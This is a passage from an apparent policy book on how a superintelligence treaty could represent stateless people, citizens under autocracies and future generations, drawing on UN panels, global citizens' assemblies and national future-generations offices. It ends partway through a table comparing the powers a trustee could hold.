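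The forty members of the UN's scientific panel on AI include people from companies and civil society, but they serve as individuals and represent nobody. Any expert could apply, and more than 2,600 did, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The Secretary-General picked the forty, with no more than two from any one country or employer, and the General Assembly appointed them.

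The General Assembly's final vote to appoint the panel was 117 to 2, with 2 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026) records that the United States, which voted against, called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. Ukraine abstained because it suspected that the Russian nominee had a conflict of interest, which members must disclose. The panel assesses evidence and does not prescribe policy, so even a member who had once been stateless would have no mandate to argue for what stateless people want.

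### A seat for the companies?

AI companies find it much easier to get into high-level meetings. In June 2026 France invited executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other firms to a working lunch with the G7 leaders. Tanner and colleagues report that in July Rwanda's president, the head of Salesforce and the head of the UN's telecommunications agency launched an AI for Good Global Commission. Its roughly 44 members include heads of state, heads of UN agencies and executives from Nvidia, Amazon and Microsoft.

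Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed giving the industry a more formal role through a standards body that would examine frontier models before they reach the American market. He would base it on FINRA, which American brokers fund and which polices them under a federal regulator's supervision. The Global's *The Politics of Inevitability* (2026) objects that the AI companies would finance their own regulator and that it would answer to Washington. Countries without frontier companies would then have to live with rules they had no part in writing.

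Supporters of a company seat can point out that AI companies know things negotiators need to know, such as how to measure or hide a training run. Companies also lobby governments in private, and a public seat would at least put some of their arguments on the record. Supporters can also cite the International Labour Organization, which has given employers votes for over a century.

At the ILO, though, employers are balanced by workers, who have the same number of votes and usually want something different. Company seats in an AI treaty would need a similar counterweight, perhaps from people whose jobs AI threatens or who must use AI systems to claim benefits. The ILO's employer delegates also come from national associations that include many kinds of companies, not from individual firms with their own votes. A handful of AI developers would share a far narrower interest, since all of them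 could profit from loose limits on training, or from strict ones that kept new competitors out.

Parties to the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty must protect their tobacco policies from the industry's commercial interests. AI companies' products can do much more good than cigarettes, and inspectors would need the companies' cooperation, so shutting them out completely would be a mistake. MacAskill's design lets companies buy shares without votes, which keeps their money and knowledge in the project. Negotiators could likewise call engineers as witnesses on chips and training runs. An AI company's chief executive has no better claim than a refugee to a vote on whom a superintelligence should serve, and the executive already has a government that listens to him.

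## Can a global citizens' assembly speak for people instead of states?

The organisers of a *citizens' assembly* choose ordinary people by lottery so that the group reflects a population. The members hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations. They don't need spokespeople, unlike refugees or workers represented by organisations, which have to show that those people chose them. If everyone on Earth had the same chance of selection, a stateless woman would have the same weight as an American, at least on average, whereas the voting rules in the draft treaties give her none.

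Organisers have held two global citizens' assemblies, one on climate change in 2021 and one on food and climate in 2026. Neither was about AI, but they show what choosing members by worldwide lottery can and can't achieve.

### Drawing lots for the whole world

Nobody has a list of everyone on Earth, so the organisers of the 2021 Global Assembly, a network of civil society groups, randomly selected places first and then people. According to Global Assembly's *The Core Assembly*, an algorithm picked 100 points using NASA data on population density, so a point was far more likely to fall in Lagos than in the Sahara. The points fell in 49 countries and territories. China and India had 18 each, the United States had five, and the Pacific islands had none.

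The organisers then looked for a local organisation near each point to act as a "community host". Each host was supposed to find four to six candidates within 200 kilometres, and together they found 675. A second lottery picked one person from each place, with the odds adjusted so that the final hundred would match the world's mix of sexes, ages, education and opinions on climate change. *Global Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis*, an evaluation by Curato, Chalaye and colleagues (2023), found that the match was close. For example, half the members were women, and 32 percent did not think climate change was a global crisis, against a target of 33 percent.

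Recruitment was less random than the algorithm. Hosts were not supposed to know the candidates, even through a mutual friend. But lockdowns ruled out knocking on doors, and one Latin American host thought it too dangerous to approach strangers in the street. Several hosts turned to friends, colleagues or acquaintances' relatives. Curato and colleagues call this "less than ideal" because it favours people who already have ties to campaign groups. They add that in a close-knit village the host will know everyone anyway.

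Even a good population register leaves organisers dependent on volunteers. For an assembly on AI in French-speaking Switzerland in 2025, the federal statistics office supplied 7,000 random addresses. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that 734 people answered the questionnaire and 177 of them, or 2.5 percent of those invited, were willing to give up four days. Of these volunteers, 49 percent had a higher education, compared with 44 percent of everyone who answered, and 7 percent placed themselves on the political right, compared with 11 percent. The organisers corrected for some of these differences when they drew the 40 members, but they could not correct for traits the questionnaire didn't cover, and people willing to spend two weekends discussing AI may differ from their neighbours in those too.

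### Sixty-eight hours on Zoom

The members of the 2021 assembly met online for 68 hours over eleven weeks, mostly in groups of four to six. One woman in South America rode a motorbike twelve kilometres to the next village for each session, then rode back for a night shift in a restaurant kitchen. The organisers worked in English, and 64 percent of members needed a translator. Some translators reduced long stories to a sentence. A member who understood Hindi noticed that the man translating for another woman was giving opinions she had not expressed.

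A committee of experts chose the evidence. Members saw it mainly in recorded videos, so they had little chance to question the speakers. Many came to see the assembly as a class and the facilitators as teachers. Curato and colleagues found that the discussions covered a narrower range of opinion than public debate does. Hardly anyone questioned economic growth. Nobody denied climate change, although 40 percent of the members had said beforehand that it was not a global crisis or that they didn't know. The evaluators suspect that the choice of evidence contributed to this, because the committee had favoured measures that governments could take within five years.

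The Global Assembly's guide for facilitators reports that 98 of the 100 members finished. Each received $600, which was at least two months' income for the 70 percent who, according to UNA-UK, earned $10 a day or less. The project cost about $1 million, or $10,000 per member. Participedia lists the Scottish Government and four foundations and climate funds among the funders.

### What governments did with the recommendations

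The members wrote a People's Declaration and presented a draft of it at the COP26 climate conference in Glasgow. Scotland's first minister spoke at the launch, and the UN Secretary-General endorsed the assembly. But no government had commissioned it or promised to reply, and Curato and colleagues found little evidence that it influenced climate policy. The members also had a very broad question to answer, which was how humanity could address the climate and ecological crisis "in a fair and effective way". Their answers were broad too, so negotiators could praise them without changing anything.

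An assembly that a government commissions is harder to ignore. President Macron set up a French climate convention in 2019, and its members made 149 proposals. *Global Citizens' Assemblies* (Bummel, Curato and colleagues, 2025) reports that the French government says it is carrying out 146 of them in full or in part. Independent researchers found that about 75 were only partly carried out. The government had to say what it had done, so people can at least dispute the figures.

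Brazil gave the second global assembly a partial version of this. As host of the COP30 conference in November 2025, it launched a "Citizens' Track" to connect local assemblies to a permanent global one, according to PR Newswire's *COP30 Presidency launches Citizens' Track to bring people's voices into climate decision-making* (2025). The assembly was smaller than planned. Democracy Without Borders had reported a plan for 300 members and CarbonCopy a plan for 150, but the final number was 105, from more than 60 countries, according to Global Citizens' Assembly's *Global assemblies*.

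The assembly's 105 members met online for 42 hours between January and March 2026 and agreed on 22 "calls to action", each with at least 85 percent support. One would reserve three-quarters of farm subsidies for sustainable practices. Support for protecting forests while phasing down industrial animal farming rose by 29 percentage points during the discussions, according to Democracy Without Borders' *How 105 citizens helped shape the world’s food and climate agenda* (2026). Its author, Rich Wilson, who works for the foundation behind the assembly, writes that nobody engineered the shift. He may be right, but without a second group that heard different experts, it is hard to tell how much the selection of evidence contributed.

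Brazil's conference presidency was to invite the assembly to report at the UN climate talks in Bonn and at COP31, according to the Global Citizens' Assembly's *People in the Lead*. Such an invitation gives members access to the talks, but it doesn't oblige any government to accept a recommendation or explain a refusal. Brazil's presidency ended when COP31 opened, so the assembly's access after that depends on other hosts.

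### What companies have asked the public about AI

Nobody has yet held a worldwide assembly of this kind on AI. Most international deliberations on the subject have been company projects. *Big Tech-driven deliberative projects* (Malkin and Alnemr, 2024) describes work commissioned by Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. Meta has run the largest, with Stanford University. Its forums are *deliberative polls*, in which a sample of people answer a survey, discuss the subject in small groups, question experts and answer the survey again. The organisers measure how opinions change, and the participants don't have to agree on a text.

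The first forum, in 2022, brought together nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries to discuss bullying in virtual reality. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) covers the 2023 forum, in which 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed how AI chatbots should behave. A later forum, on AI agents that carry out tasks on a user's behalf, drew participants from Turkey, Saudi Arabia, India, Nigeria and South Africa. Each country deliberated separately, so participants never met people from the other countries. *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute, reports that participants liked the idea of agents but wanted to keep control, and were less comfortable with agents that completed tasks without showing what they were doing.

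These numbers show that thousands of people in very different countries can discuss AI sensibly. However, the companies chose the questions, so participants could help decide how chatbots should treat them but not whether the companies should build more powerful ones. Bummel and colleagues note that Meta's AI team drew up the agenda with Stanford, and that OpenAI left controversial subjects such as data transparency out of a similar project.

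### Plans for an assembly on AI

In 2024 Connected by Data, a British campaign group, published five templates for global deliberation on AI:

- citizens review the AI summits and the scientific reports written for them
- an independent global assembly meets on AI
- groups around the world hold linked local dialogues
- software collects and sorts the views of a much larger number of people
- organisers add AI to the agenda of deliberations they already plan to hold

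A review of summits already has an audience, but governments choose its subject. An independent assembly can choose its own, but it may end up like the 2021 assembly, which nobody was obliged to listen to.

The group's later plan tries to combine the two. In *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, Davies proposes feeding the results of local and international deliberations into official meetings through "docking points", fixed moments when officials hear and respond to them. The main targets are the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance and the 2027 AI summit in Geneva. Supporters launched the citizens' track at a roundtable in Geneva in July 2026, alongside the first Dialogue, according to Connected by Data (2026). The 2021 organisers also spoke of "docking" with COP26, but no government had agreed in advance to respond.

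Bummel and colleagues would get that agreement from the UN General Assembly, which can create new bodies by a vote, without a treaty, under Article 22 of the UN Charter. They want it to set up a permanent office with standard rules, through which any UN body could call a citizens' assembly. The body that called it would have to explain in good time why it accepted or rejected each recommendation. No state has a veto in the General Assembly, which appointed its scientific panel on AI over American opposition, so the United States could not block the office. But it could refuse to fund the office or ignore the recommendations. A treaty on superintelligence could address this by including the duty to reply, which would then bind the parties that control the technology.

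The political theorist Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, worries that a global assembly would take too long. Her 2026 plan has three stages. First, AI companies would use their chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of users what they want from AI and what it should never do, and several models would combine the answers into a draft within months. Next, people would discuss and correct the draft in online groups. Finally, national assemblies, with referendums where possible, would lead up to a global assembly that could approve, amend or replace the draft. If AI advanced too fast for the last stage, the world would at least have the first draft.

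Landemore admits that the draft would have limited legitimacy. About a third of humanity is offline, and she cites an investigation by *The Economist* that found AI models often hold more extreme values than the average person in any of 88 countries. She answers that men wrote most early democratic constitutions without women, and later generations corrected them. That defence depends on later correction, so it works for a declaration of principles, which is all she proposes, but would fail if a company or council built the draft into a superintelligence that nobody could change.

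### How many members does it take to include one stateless person?

About 4.5 million of the world's 8.2 billion people are stateless, so a randomly chosen person has a *p* = 0.00055 chance of being stateless. The chance that an assembly of *n* randomly chosen people has no stateless member is (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Members | Stateless members expected | Chance of having none |
|---|---|---|
| 105 (the 2026 assembly) | 0.06 | 94% |
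| 500 | 0.27 | 76% |
| 1,000 | 0.55 | 58% |
| 5,460 | 3.0 | 5% |

An assembly would therefore need about 5,500 members to have a 95 percent chance of including at least one stateless person. At the 2021 cost per member, that would come to about $55 million. Bummel and colleagues cite a scholar named Pope, who also estimated that a proper sample of humanity would need more than 5,000 people, and they conclude that an assembly that large could not work. The official count of stateless people is probably too low, however, and if the true number were 10 million, about 2,500 members would be enough.

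These figures assume that the organisers draw each member separately. Taking ten people from each of 100 places might save money, but it would make the assembly more likely to miss stateless people, who tend to live close together. If they all lived in districts where they made up a tenth of the population, the chance that an assembly of 1,000 had none would rise from 58 to 70 percent.

Even if one stateless person were selected, she might be a Rohingya woman from Bangladesh who knew nothing about statelessness in Côte d'Ivoire. The usual remedy is to reserve places. *How to constitute global citizens forums* compares random selection with choosing people for their viewpoints or because a decision affects them, and suggests combining these methods.

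If an assembly of 1,000 reserved ten seats for stateless people, their share of the seats would be about eighteen times their share of the world's population. Everyone else would lose little. India's expected number of members, for example, would fall from 178 to 176. The loss would grow if more groups received reserved seats. If twenty small groups had ten seats each, India would expect only 142 members, and Indians could fairly object to losing a fifth of their seats.

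Pollsters who want to hear from a small group often interview extra members of it and then count each of them for less. An assembly could do the same, letting the ten stateless members speak as much as anyone but giving each about an eighteenth of a vote. That would restore proportionality, but it would be demeaning to the stateless members. Since the assembly only makes recommendations, it would be simpler to give everyone a full vote and publish both the weighted and unweighted results. Ten votes in a thousand would change the outcome only when it was very close. The stateless members could have more influence by telling the other 990 what it is like to live without papers.

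The organisers would also have to find these ten people safely. Bangladesh has registered most of the Rohingya in its camps, so a lottery there would be easier than in many countries. But Human Rights Watch reported in 2021 that Bangladesh had shared refugees' data with the government they had fled, Myanmar's, in many cases without their informed consent, so refugees might reasonably refuse to join another list.

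### Members who live under autocracies

Twenty-three of the 100 places in the 2021 lottery were in China, Russia, Iran, Syria and Cuba. An autocrat might tolerate a lottery more easily than an elected world parliament. Supporters of a global assembly argued in 2011 that a lottery would not pressure a one-party state to change how it chooses its leaders, according to *The Global Climate Assembly* by De Pryck, Chalaye and colleagues.

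A government can tolerate an assembly and still restrict how its organisers recruit. Hosts under authoritarian governments told Curato and colleagues that it was hard to approach strangers about a political event online. Official recognition of such an event could take at least a year, and regional organisers had to get legal advice on how to pay the hosts. A host who needs a permit has a good reason to avoid dissidents, and the lottery can only draw from the people the host has found.

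Members may also be afraid to speak. The host often sat beside the member, ran the computer and supplied the translator. This is helpful in a free country, but in a police state it means that at least one local person hears any criticism a member makes of her government, and might report her. Climate change is also a fairly safe subject in most autocracies, since their governments usually say they oppose it. It would be much riskier to discuss whether a state may use AI to watch its citizens.

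Organisers could reduce the danger by hiring translators abroad, keeping members' names secret and holding secret ballots, but none of this would help a member whose phone the police could search. They could also reserve places for exiles, who can speak freely. But exiles may have lost touch with life at home, and they left partly because they disagreed with the government.

The voting rule affects how much damage intimidation can do. Countries without multiparty elections for their top offices would have about 28 percent of the members, matching their share of the world's people. If their governments controlled all of those votes, about 69 percent of the other members could still pass a recommendation by a simple majority. An assembly that required 85 percent support, the level that every call to action reached in 2026, could not pass anything these governments opposed.

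A government might also welcome an assembly just to make itself look legitimate. Bummel and colleagues cite Baogang He, who studied local deliberation in China and found that it helps the regime gain legitimacy and survive. He still thought some influence was better for citizens than none. If a global assembly with 18 Chinese members endorsed an AI treaty, the Chinese government could claim that its people had consented, even if none of the 18 had felt able to object.

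### Must everyone else defer blindly?

Even if the organisers solved all of this and produced a perfect sample whose members spoke freely, the philosopher Cristina Lafont would deny that it could decide for everyone. In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), she argues that giving a lottery assembly the power to decide would mean expecting all other citizens to defer to it blindly.

Deliberation is supposed to change people's minds. Once it has, an assembly's members no longer think like the public they were drawn from, so someone outside the assembly can't assume that they decided as she would have. She may agree with the minority who lost. Voters defer to politicians too, but they can choose a candidate who shares their views and vote out one who betrays them, which people outside the assembly can't do with its members.

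In the 2026 assembly, for example, members' views on forests and animal farming moved 29 points after weeks of hearing evidence. A cattle farmer in Paraguay who heard none of that evidence was given no reason to change his mind, so the members became less like him as the discussion changed theirs.

Lafont would still have assemblies address the public, by showing citizens how opinion might change with better information and by pressing politicians to explain themselves. For that to work, people have to hear about the assemblies. Curato and colleagues found 56 English-language online articles about the 2021 assembly, and its Twitter account had 2,225 followers.

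Landemore defends choosing representatives by lottery, notably in *Open Democracy* (2020). In her view, people can represent others democratically without being elected if everyone has an equal chance to serve and the members change regularly. Elections favour the rich, the confident and the well connected. Citizens also need not defer blindly to the assembly if it publishes its evidence and reasons and they can challenge the result, for instance through a referendum.

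An equal chance of being selected means much less in a global assembly than in one for a small region. If a new assembly of 1,000 people met every year for sixty years, each person would have roughly a one in 140,000 chance of serving. Almost no one would ever serve, so the answer to Lafont has to rest on published reasons and on people's power to challenge the assembly.

Ireland shows how a referendum can supply that power. An assembly recommended legalising abortion, and in 2018 two-thirds of voters agreed. In 2024 voters rejected two constitutional changes, on the family and on women's role in the home, that were based on another assembly's work but reworded by the government. Voters made the final decision both times. But a worldwide series of national referendums would again exclude stateless people, who can't vote in any of them, and autocrats would count their own countries' votes.

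Bummel and colleagues accept much of Lafont's conclusion. They want global assemblies to advise, not decide, because the members answer to nobody. That seems right for a Norwegian, who would otherwise lose influence to strangers she can't remove. But Lafont contrasts assemblies with elections, and no elected government answers to a Rohingya refugee. Under a council of two, the refugee would already have to defer blindly to Washington and Beijing. A global assembly would be the only body in the process that might include someone like her.

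A power to delay might suit both the assembly and the council. The assembly could send a proposed alignment target back to the council with its reasons, but could not write one itself. If the assembly was wrong, its mistake would cause a delay, and outsiders could use that time to argue. This would work only while a ban on building superintelligence remained in force, because delay would otherwise favour whoever was already running the most powerful AI.

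### What to ask an assembly about superintelligence

*What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* (Xiyue, 2026) separates four tasks that people tend to lump together as AI governance. Assemblies are well suited to saying what a society values and how much risk it will accept, and to judging afterwards whether officials acted properly. They are badly suited to working out why an AI system has failed, which takes speed, specialist knowledge and sometimes secret information. Officials must also choose how to respond to an emergency, but an assembly can set limits in advance on what they may do.

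An assembly chosen by lottery could usefully say whether stateless people should count equally with citizens, whether one person's wish to harm another should carry any weight, or which decisions humans should never hand over to AI. It would have nothing to add on the technical questions engineers would have to decide under a treaty on superintelligence, such as whether a data centre was hiding a training run or whether 10²⁴ operations was a sensible limit.

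Some of the most important questions combine the two. Suppose experts estimated that halting development for ten more years would cut the risk of catastrophe from 10 percent to 2 percent, but would also delay treatments that could save 50 million lives. Members could not check the estimates, but they could decide whether the wait was worth it. The experts would have no special authority to make that judgment, and a council of two governments would have its own interest in the answer.

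Experts on AI disagree about such estimates far more than climate scientists disagree about warming, so the choice of witnesses could determine the result. Witnesses from the AI companies might lead an assembly to a different recommendation than witnesses from the institute that drafted the ban. An assembly should have both sides question each other in front of its members, not just show recorded videos as in 2021. Members should also be able to call their own witnesses.

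The question also needs to be narrow enough for a council to answer. A broad question such as "Whom should AI serve?" would probably produce a declaration that every government could praise. If the council were asked whether the treaty should give a stateless person the same weight as a citizen of a party, it would have to answer yes or no, and the parties would have to defend any refusal to follow the answer.

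Finally, an assembly takes time to set up. The organisers of the 2026 assembly began looking for local hosts in September 2025 and finished the discussions the following March, according to Global Citizens' Assembly's *The Civic Assembly*. MacAskill's convention on superintelligence would begin once an intelligence explosion was under way and might last only a month. Its delegates could therefore consult a global assembly only if the assembly's members had already been chosen and had already heard most of the evidence.

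## Can trustees speak for future people?

A *trustee* is a person or body charged with acting for people who cannot instruct or dismiss it. Someone who will be born in 2150 can't answer a survey, join an assembly or dismiss the official who claims to act for her.

Courts already handle a small version of this problem. Since 1958, English judges have been able to approve changes to a family trust on behalf of beneficiaries who are not yet born, generally only if the changes would benefit them. This is manageable because nearly everyone prefers more money to less. But a trustee under a treaty on superintelligence would have to judge what people will need from a technology that nobody has seen, and her decisions would affect which people are born.

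### Would they have existed anyway?

Suppose governments must choose in 2030 between building a superintelligence at once and waiting twenty years. Building it at once makes people rich for a few generations but leaves those alive in 2200 with lives that are harder, though still worth living. The choice also changes where people work, whom they meet and when they have children. A couple who conceive a month later have a different child, and such differences spread until, by 2200, the two policies have produced entirely different populations. A woman born in 2200 after governments chose to build at once can't say that waiting would have been better for her, because she would never have existed if they had waited.

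The British philosopher Derek Parfit called this the *non-identity problem* in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He argued that if the same number of people will live either way, it is worse if those who live are worse off than the others would have been, so the hasty choice could still be the worse one. On this view, a trustee acts for whoever turns out to be alive in 2200, much as an architect designs a school for pupils she will never meet. But Parfit never found a principle that satisfied him for choices that also change how many people will live.

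The American lawyer Edith Brown Weiss gave rights to generations instead of individuals. In her theory of a *planetary trust*, from the 1980s, each generation benefits from the earth's natural and cultural resources and holds them in trust for later generations. It must pass on options as diverse as those it received, a planet in no worse condition, and fair access to both. A generation can have a claim to these things whoever its members are. Brown Weiss also wanted principles that did not require one generation to predict another's values. A treaty that permanently fixed a superintelligence's alignment target would break the duty to pass on options, since no later generation could choose a different one.

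Having a duty toward future people may not amount to representing them. Santos Campos (2024), in *The Semi-Future Democracy*, suggests testing the idea on the past, since people alive today were once future people. He asks whether medieval landlords governed us, and whether the dictators of past centuries represented us when they spoke about their nation's future. His students tend to agree that they have duties toward future people, but they are often divided on questions like these.

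Under Santos Campos's own theory, governments should respond to future people's objective interests, meaning roughly what is good for them whatever they want. Some of these interests are easy to guess. People in 2200 will presumably need clean water, if they still have bodies, and will not want an AI to torture them. Nobody knows whether they will want to live in space or share their planet with digital minds. In *Institutional Innovations for Future Generations*, Averchenkova, Hickey and colleagues list the difficulty of determining future people's precise interests as one reason democracies neglect them. A trustee can therefore defend clean water with some confidence, but she would mostly be guessing if she chose one way of life over another.

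### What happened to the offices governments created

Several countries have set up offices for future generations. The figures in the table come from Rose and Hoffmann (2026), in *Democratic Governance for the Future*.

| Office | Mandate | Strongest power | Staff and yearly budget | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel, from 2001 | Most domestic policy | Delay a bill while assessing it | Up to 4; about €400,000 | Vacant from 2006, abolished in 2010 |
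| Hungary, from 2008 | The environment | Suspend harmful administrative measures until a legal review | 35; just under €1 million | Lost its independence after 2011 |
| Malta, from 2012 | Sustainable development | Request information and propose measures | Five members and a secretary; €70,000 | All members resigned in 2015; new ones since 2016 |
| Wales, from 2016 | The plans of 56 public bodies | Make a body publish its reasons for rejecting advice | 27; about £1.6 million | Still operating |

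Tommy Lapid, who led a small liberal party, proposed Israel's commission. His original bill would have made ministers consult the commissioner, but the final law confined the office mostly to the Knesset, Israel's parliament. The only commissioner was a retired judge, Shlomo Shoham. *Commission for Future Generations in the Knesset* (Shoham and Lamay, 2006), a chapter of the *Handbook of Intergenerational Justice*, describes the commission's work.

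Committees had to give Shoham reasonable time to prepare an opinion on a bill. This power mattered most just before a budget vote, because a Knesset that failed to pass the budget by March had to dissolve. A few days before the vote on the 2003 budget, the government wanted to postpone a law that would bring thousands of children with special needs into ordinary schools. Postponing it would have saved less than 1 percent of the budget. Shoham told officials that he would ask for more time if necessary, and the government backed down.

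Those children were already alive. Shoham counted the next baby to be born as a member of a future generation, and he also agreed to act for today's children. This gave him popular causes and made any conflict between present and future people less visible. Rose and Hoffmann credit his office with success in 93 of 166 legislative initiatives and with helping to bring about a law on air pollution.

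The law required a commissioner, but the Knesset left the post empty when Shoham's term ended in 2006 and abolished the office four years later. According to the Foundation for Democracy and Sustainable Development's *Knesset Commission for Future Generations* (2017), members objected to the cost and to the commissioner's power to interfere in their work. One complained that the office was "determining morally what is good and what is bad".

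The objection about cost is weak, since the office cost each Israeli about six euro cents a year. The objection about power is more serious, because nobody had elected Shoham and he could endanger a budget and with it the parliament. He rarely used the power for that reason, but a simple majority could still abolish his office. The commission argued in a brochure, republished by the World Future Council (2016), that a country worried about its survival needs such an office even more than others do. Shoham found that this worry was also the biggest obstacle to long-term policy. Governments that believed they were losing an AI race would probably be just as impatient with a trustee.

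Hungary's ombudsman had broader support. A civic group campaigned for years, and parliament passed the law almost unanimously in 2007 after narrowing the mandate to the environment. Only a two-thirds vote could remove the ombudsman. In Sándor Fülöp's first eighteen months as ombudsman, his office handled 422 complaints and opened 271 investigations. It stopped a planning change in Budapest that would have paved over more land, and got a factory to meet noise rules.

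But in 2010 Viktor Orbán's coalition won two-thirds of the seats. The next year it placed the ombudsman under another commissioner, who must now agree before the ombudsman can act. Fülöp resigned in 2012. Orbán's successors also have a two-thirds majority. According to the Polish research institute OSW (2026), they are using it to dismantle the rules that entrenched his party. They could also use it to restore the ombudsman's independence.

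The Welsh commissioner can't delay or suspend anything. The best-known test of the office concerned a relief road for the M4 motorway near Newport, which would have cost well over £1 billion. The first commissioner, Sophie Howe, opposed it, and First Minister Mark Drakeford rejected it in 2019. He cited the cost and the damage to wetlands, so he might have decided the same way without her. The matter was still unsettled in October 2026, when her successor, Derek Walker, urged the government ahead of a major announcement on the motorway not to "take Wales backwards" (Price, 2026, *Future Generations Commissioner issues warning to Welsh Government over M4 plans*). Wales's auditor general found that the law behind the office had influenced some planning and everyday decisions but "is not driving the system-wide change that was intended".

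Four cases are too few to establish a rule, but the two offices that could delay other people's decisions lost their independence or closed within a decade, while the two that mainly advise have survived. An AI treaty could protect a trustee better than a national law can. Under the book's draft, any party can block an amendment, so a single government that supported the office could keep it from being abolished. Under MacAskill's plan, two-thirds of the votes could abolish it, and the United States might hold that share alone. Governments could also leave the post vacant, as Israel did, or underfund the office, as Malta did. The treaty would need to guarantee the budget and let someone else, perhaps a court, fill the post if governments didn't.

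### Declarations without a trustee

The UN has discussed a trustee for future people for more than thirty years. Malta proposed international guardians during the negotiations for the 1992 Rio summit. The UN Secretary-General's report *Intergenerational solidarity and the needs of future generations* (2013) considered a high commissioner or a special envoy. In 2021, António Guterres proposed an envoy and suggested that the idle Trusteeship Council, which had once supervised former colonies, act for future generations.

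Governments agreed to much less in September 2024, when they adopted a Declaration on Future Generations that is not legally binding. In it they promised to take into account the interests of future generations, defined as all those that do not yet exist and will inherit the planet. They only took note of the proposal for an envoy. A year later Guterres had not filled the post, and the UN was cutting jobs to save money. His term ends on 31 December 2026, so the proposal may pass to his successor. The General Assembly is due to review the declaration at a high-level meeting during the session that begins in 2028.

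Human rights experts went further in the Maastricht Principles on the Human Rights of Future Generations (2023). They argue that human rights treaties contain no time limit, so a state may not discriminate against people because they will be born later. They also want future generations to have effective representation in decisions that could affect their rights. To avoid disputes about abortion, the experts added that the principles give no embryo or foetus a right to be born. A judge could cite the principles, but no government has to follow them. Neither text gives anyone standing to sue on behalf of a person born in 2150, or creates a court that could order a remedy.

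### Asking people to speak for the future

Researchers in Japan have tested whether people decide differently when someone is assigned to speak for later generations. The economist Tatsuyoshi Saijo led the development of this method, called *Future Design*. In a 2017 experiment, Yoshio Kamijo, Saijo and colleagues had groups of three choose between 3,600 yen and 2,700 yen to share. If a group took the larger sum, both options fell by 900 yen for the next group. Twenty-eight percent of ordinary groups took the smaller sum, compared with 60 percent of groups in which one member was assigned to speak for later groups.

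Yahaba, a town in northern Japan, tried the method on real policy. Two groups of residents planned the town's future as themselves, and two others planned it as if they were living in 2060. All four then negotiated a joint list of measures, more than half of which had come from the two groups planning as residents of 2060.

Giving people this job can clearly change what they choose. It is harder to tell whether they choose what future people would want. In the experiment, the next group obviously wanted more yen, and only a few dollars were at stake. The residents speaking for 2060 could only imagine what people would want then, and nobody could correct them.

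In 2021, the philosophers Tyler John and William MacAskill proposed a more permanent version called a *futures assembly*, a citizens' assembly with an explicit mandate to act for future generations. Since members would never run for re-election, they could support policies whose benefits are slow to appear. In *Securing Political Accountability to Future Generations with Retrospective Accountability*, John cites Ireland's assembly, which shaped the country's climate plan and its abortion referendum. He also cites Britain's climate assembly, where 98 percent of members said they had understood almost everything their groups discussed, and 94 percent felt respected by those who disagreed with them.

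These figures are about how well living people talked to one another. A Japanese study that John cites is more relevant. When researchers asked parents to vote on behalf of their children, a sizable minority chose a different party from their usual one. But parents know their children, and the children can eventually tell them they were wrong.

John would therefore tie members' pension bonuses to results. Thirty years after an assembly made its decisions, a later assembly would judge how they had turned out and set the bonuses. That later assembly's successors would set its own bonuses after another thirty years, so it would have a reason to judge as they would want. In theory, this chain could make today's members care about people centuries away.

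The chain could also unravel if everyone knew which assembly would be the last, because nobody could reward that one for judging fairly. The assembly before it might then expect an arbitrary verdict and stop caring, and so might the one before that, all the way back to the present. John suggests choosing a final assembly that everyone trusts to be fair, much as people trust juries, or leaving the end date open so that no assembly knows it is the last. But in an open-ended chain, each assembly has reason to do whatever it expects the next to reward. As John admits, corrupt assemblies could keep rewarding one another for corruption.

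The scheme also has to last long enough to pay the bonus. If a member thinks the scheme has an 80 percent chance of surviving for thirty years, a promised bonus of $100,000 is worth at most $80,000 to her. If she puts the chance at 10 percent, which the record in Israel and Hungary could justify, the bonus is worth at most $10,000, and a company that wanted her vote could easily offer more.

Superintelligence could prevent the audit or bias it. If it killed everyone, nobody would be left to withhold the bonuses. If it locked in one ruler's values, the auditors of 2060 would owe their existence to the decision they were judging, and they might have grown up admiring the ruler and so reward the people who had put him in power.

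### Votes for whoever creates the most people

Giving future people votes in proportion to their numbers would reward whoever created the most people, and superintelligence could make creating them very easy. The rule has this problem even though it might seem fairer for a trustee for billions to count for more than one government.

In *Liberalism Forever* (August 2026), Goldstein and Salib describe the problem that would arise if AI systems could vote. Raising a human is expensive, and children often disagree with their parents about politics. An AI would be much cheaper to copy, and its maker could tune its preferences, so anyone with enough computing power could create enough voters to decide an election. If one AI voter and its copies doubled in number every day, they would outnumber humanity after 33 days, since 2³³ is about 8.6 billion.

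Votes for future people are even easier to abuse, because a faction would only have to promise to create those people. Suppose a trustee casts one vote for each person who will live in the next thousand years. Under plan A, 100 billion humans will live. Under plan B, a company will fill its data centres with 100 trillion digital people who all approve of plan B. If the trustee counts everyone who might live under either plan, plan B wins by a thousand to one, and the company can widen the margin by raising its forecast. If she counts only those who will actually live, she has to know which plan will win before she can count the votes.

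Goldstein and Salib suggest several protections for elections. The law could deny the vote to AIs that only do what a particular human wants, since their votes would duplicate that person's. It could also cap the share of votes that all AIs hold together, limit how fast they reproduce, or require random variation in the political views of new ones. A constitution would have to entrench such rules so that an ordinary majority could not repeal them. They add that the best rule depends partly on whether AIs have wellbeing that matters morally.

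A cap on AIs' share of the vote reduces the reward for making copies but doesn't remove it. If AIs held 20 percent of the votes, someone who controlled all the AIs would need the support of just over 37.5 percent of humans for a majority (30 of the remaining 80 points). Rivals would keep racing to create AIs, because whoever made the most would control most of the 20 percent. Forethought's plan to fix each country's voting weight in advance would remove countries' incentive to race each other. A treaty could likewise give future people a fixed share, however many there might be.

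### A vote, a delay or a duty

A fixed share is one of several powers a treaty could create whose strength would not depend on population.

| Power | What the trustee must know | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed vote | What future people would want on every question | Too small to matter, or a lot of power for an unelected official |
| Delaying irreversible acts | Whether an act can be undone | Waiting has costs, and governments can simply wait |
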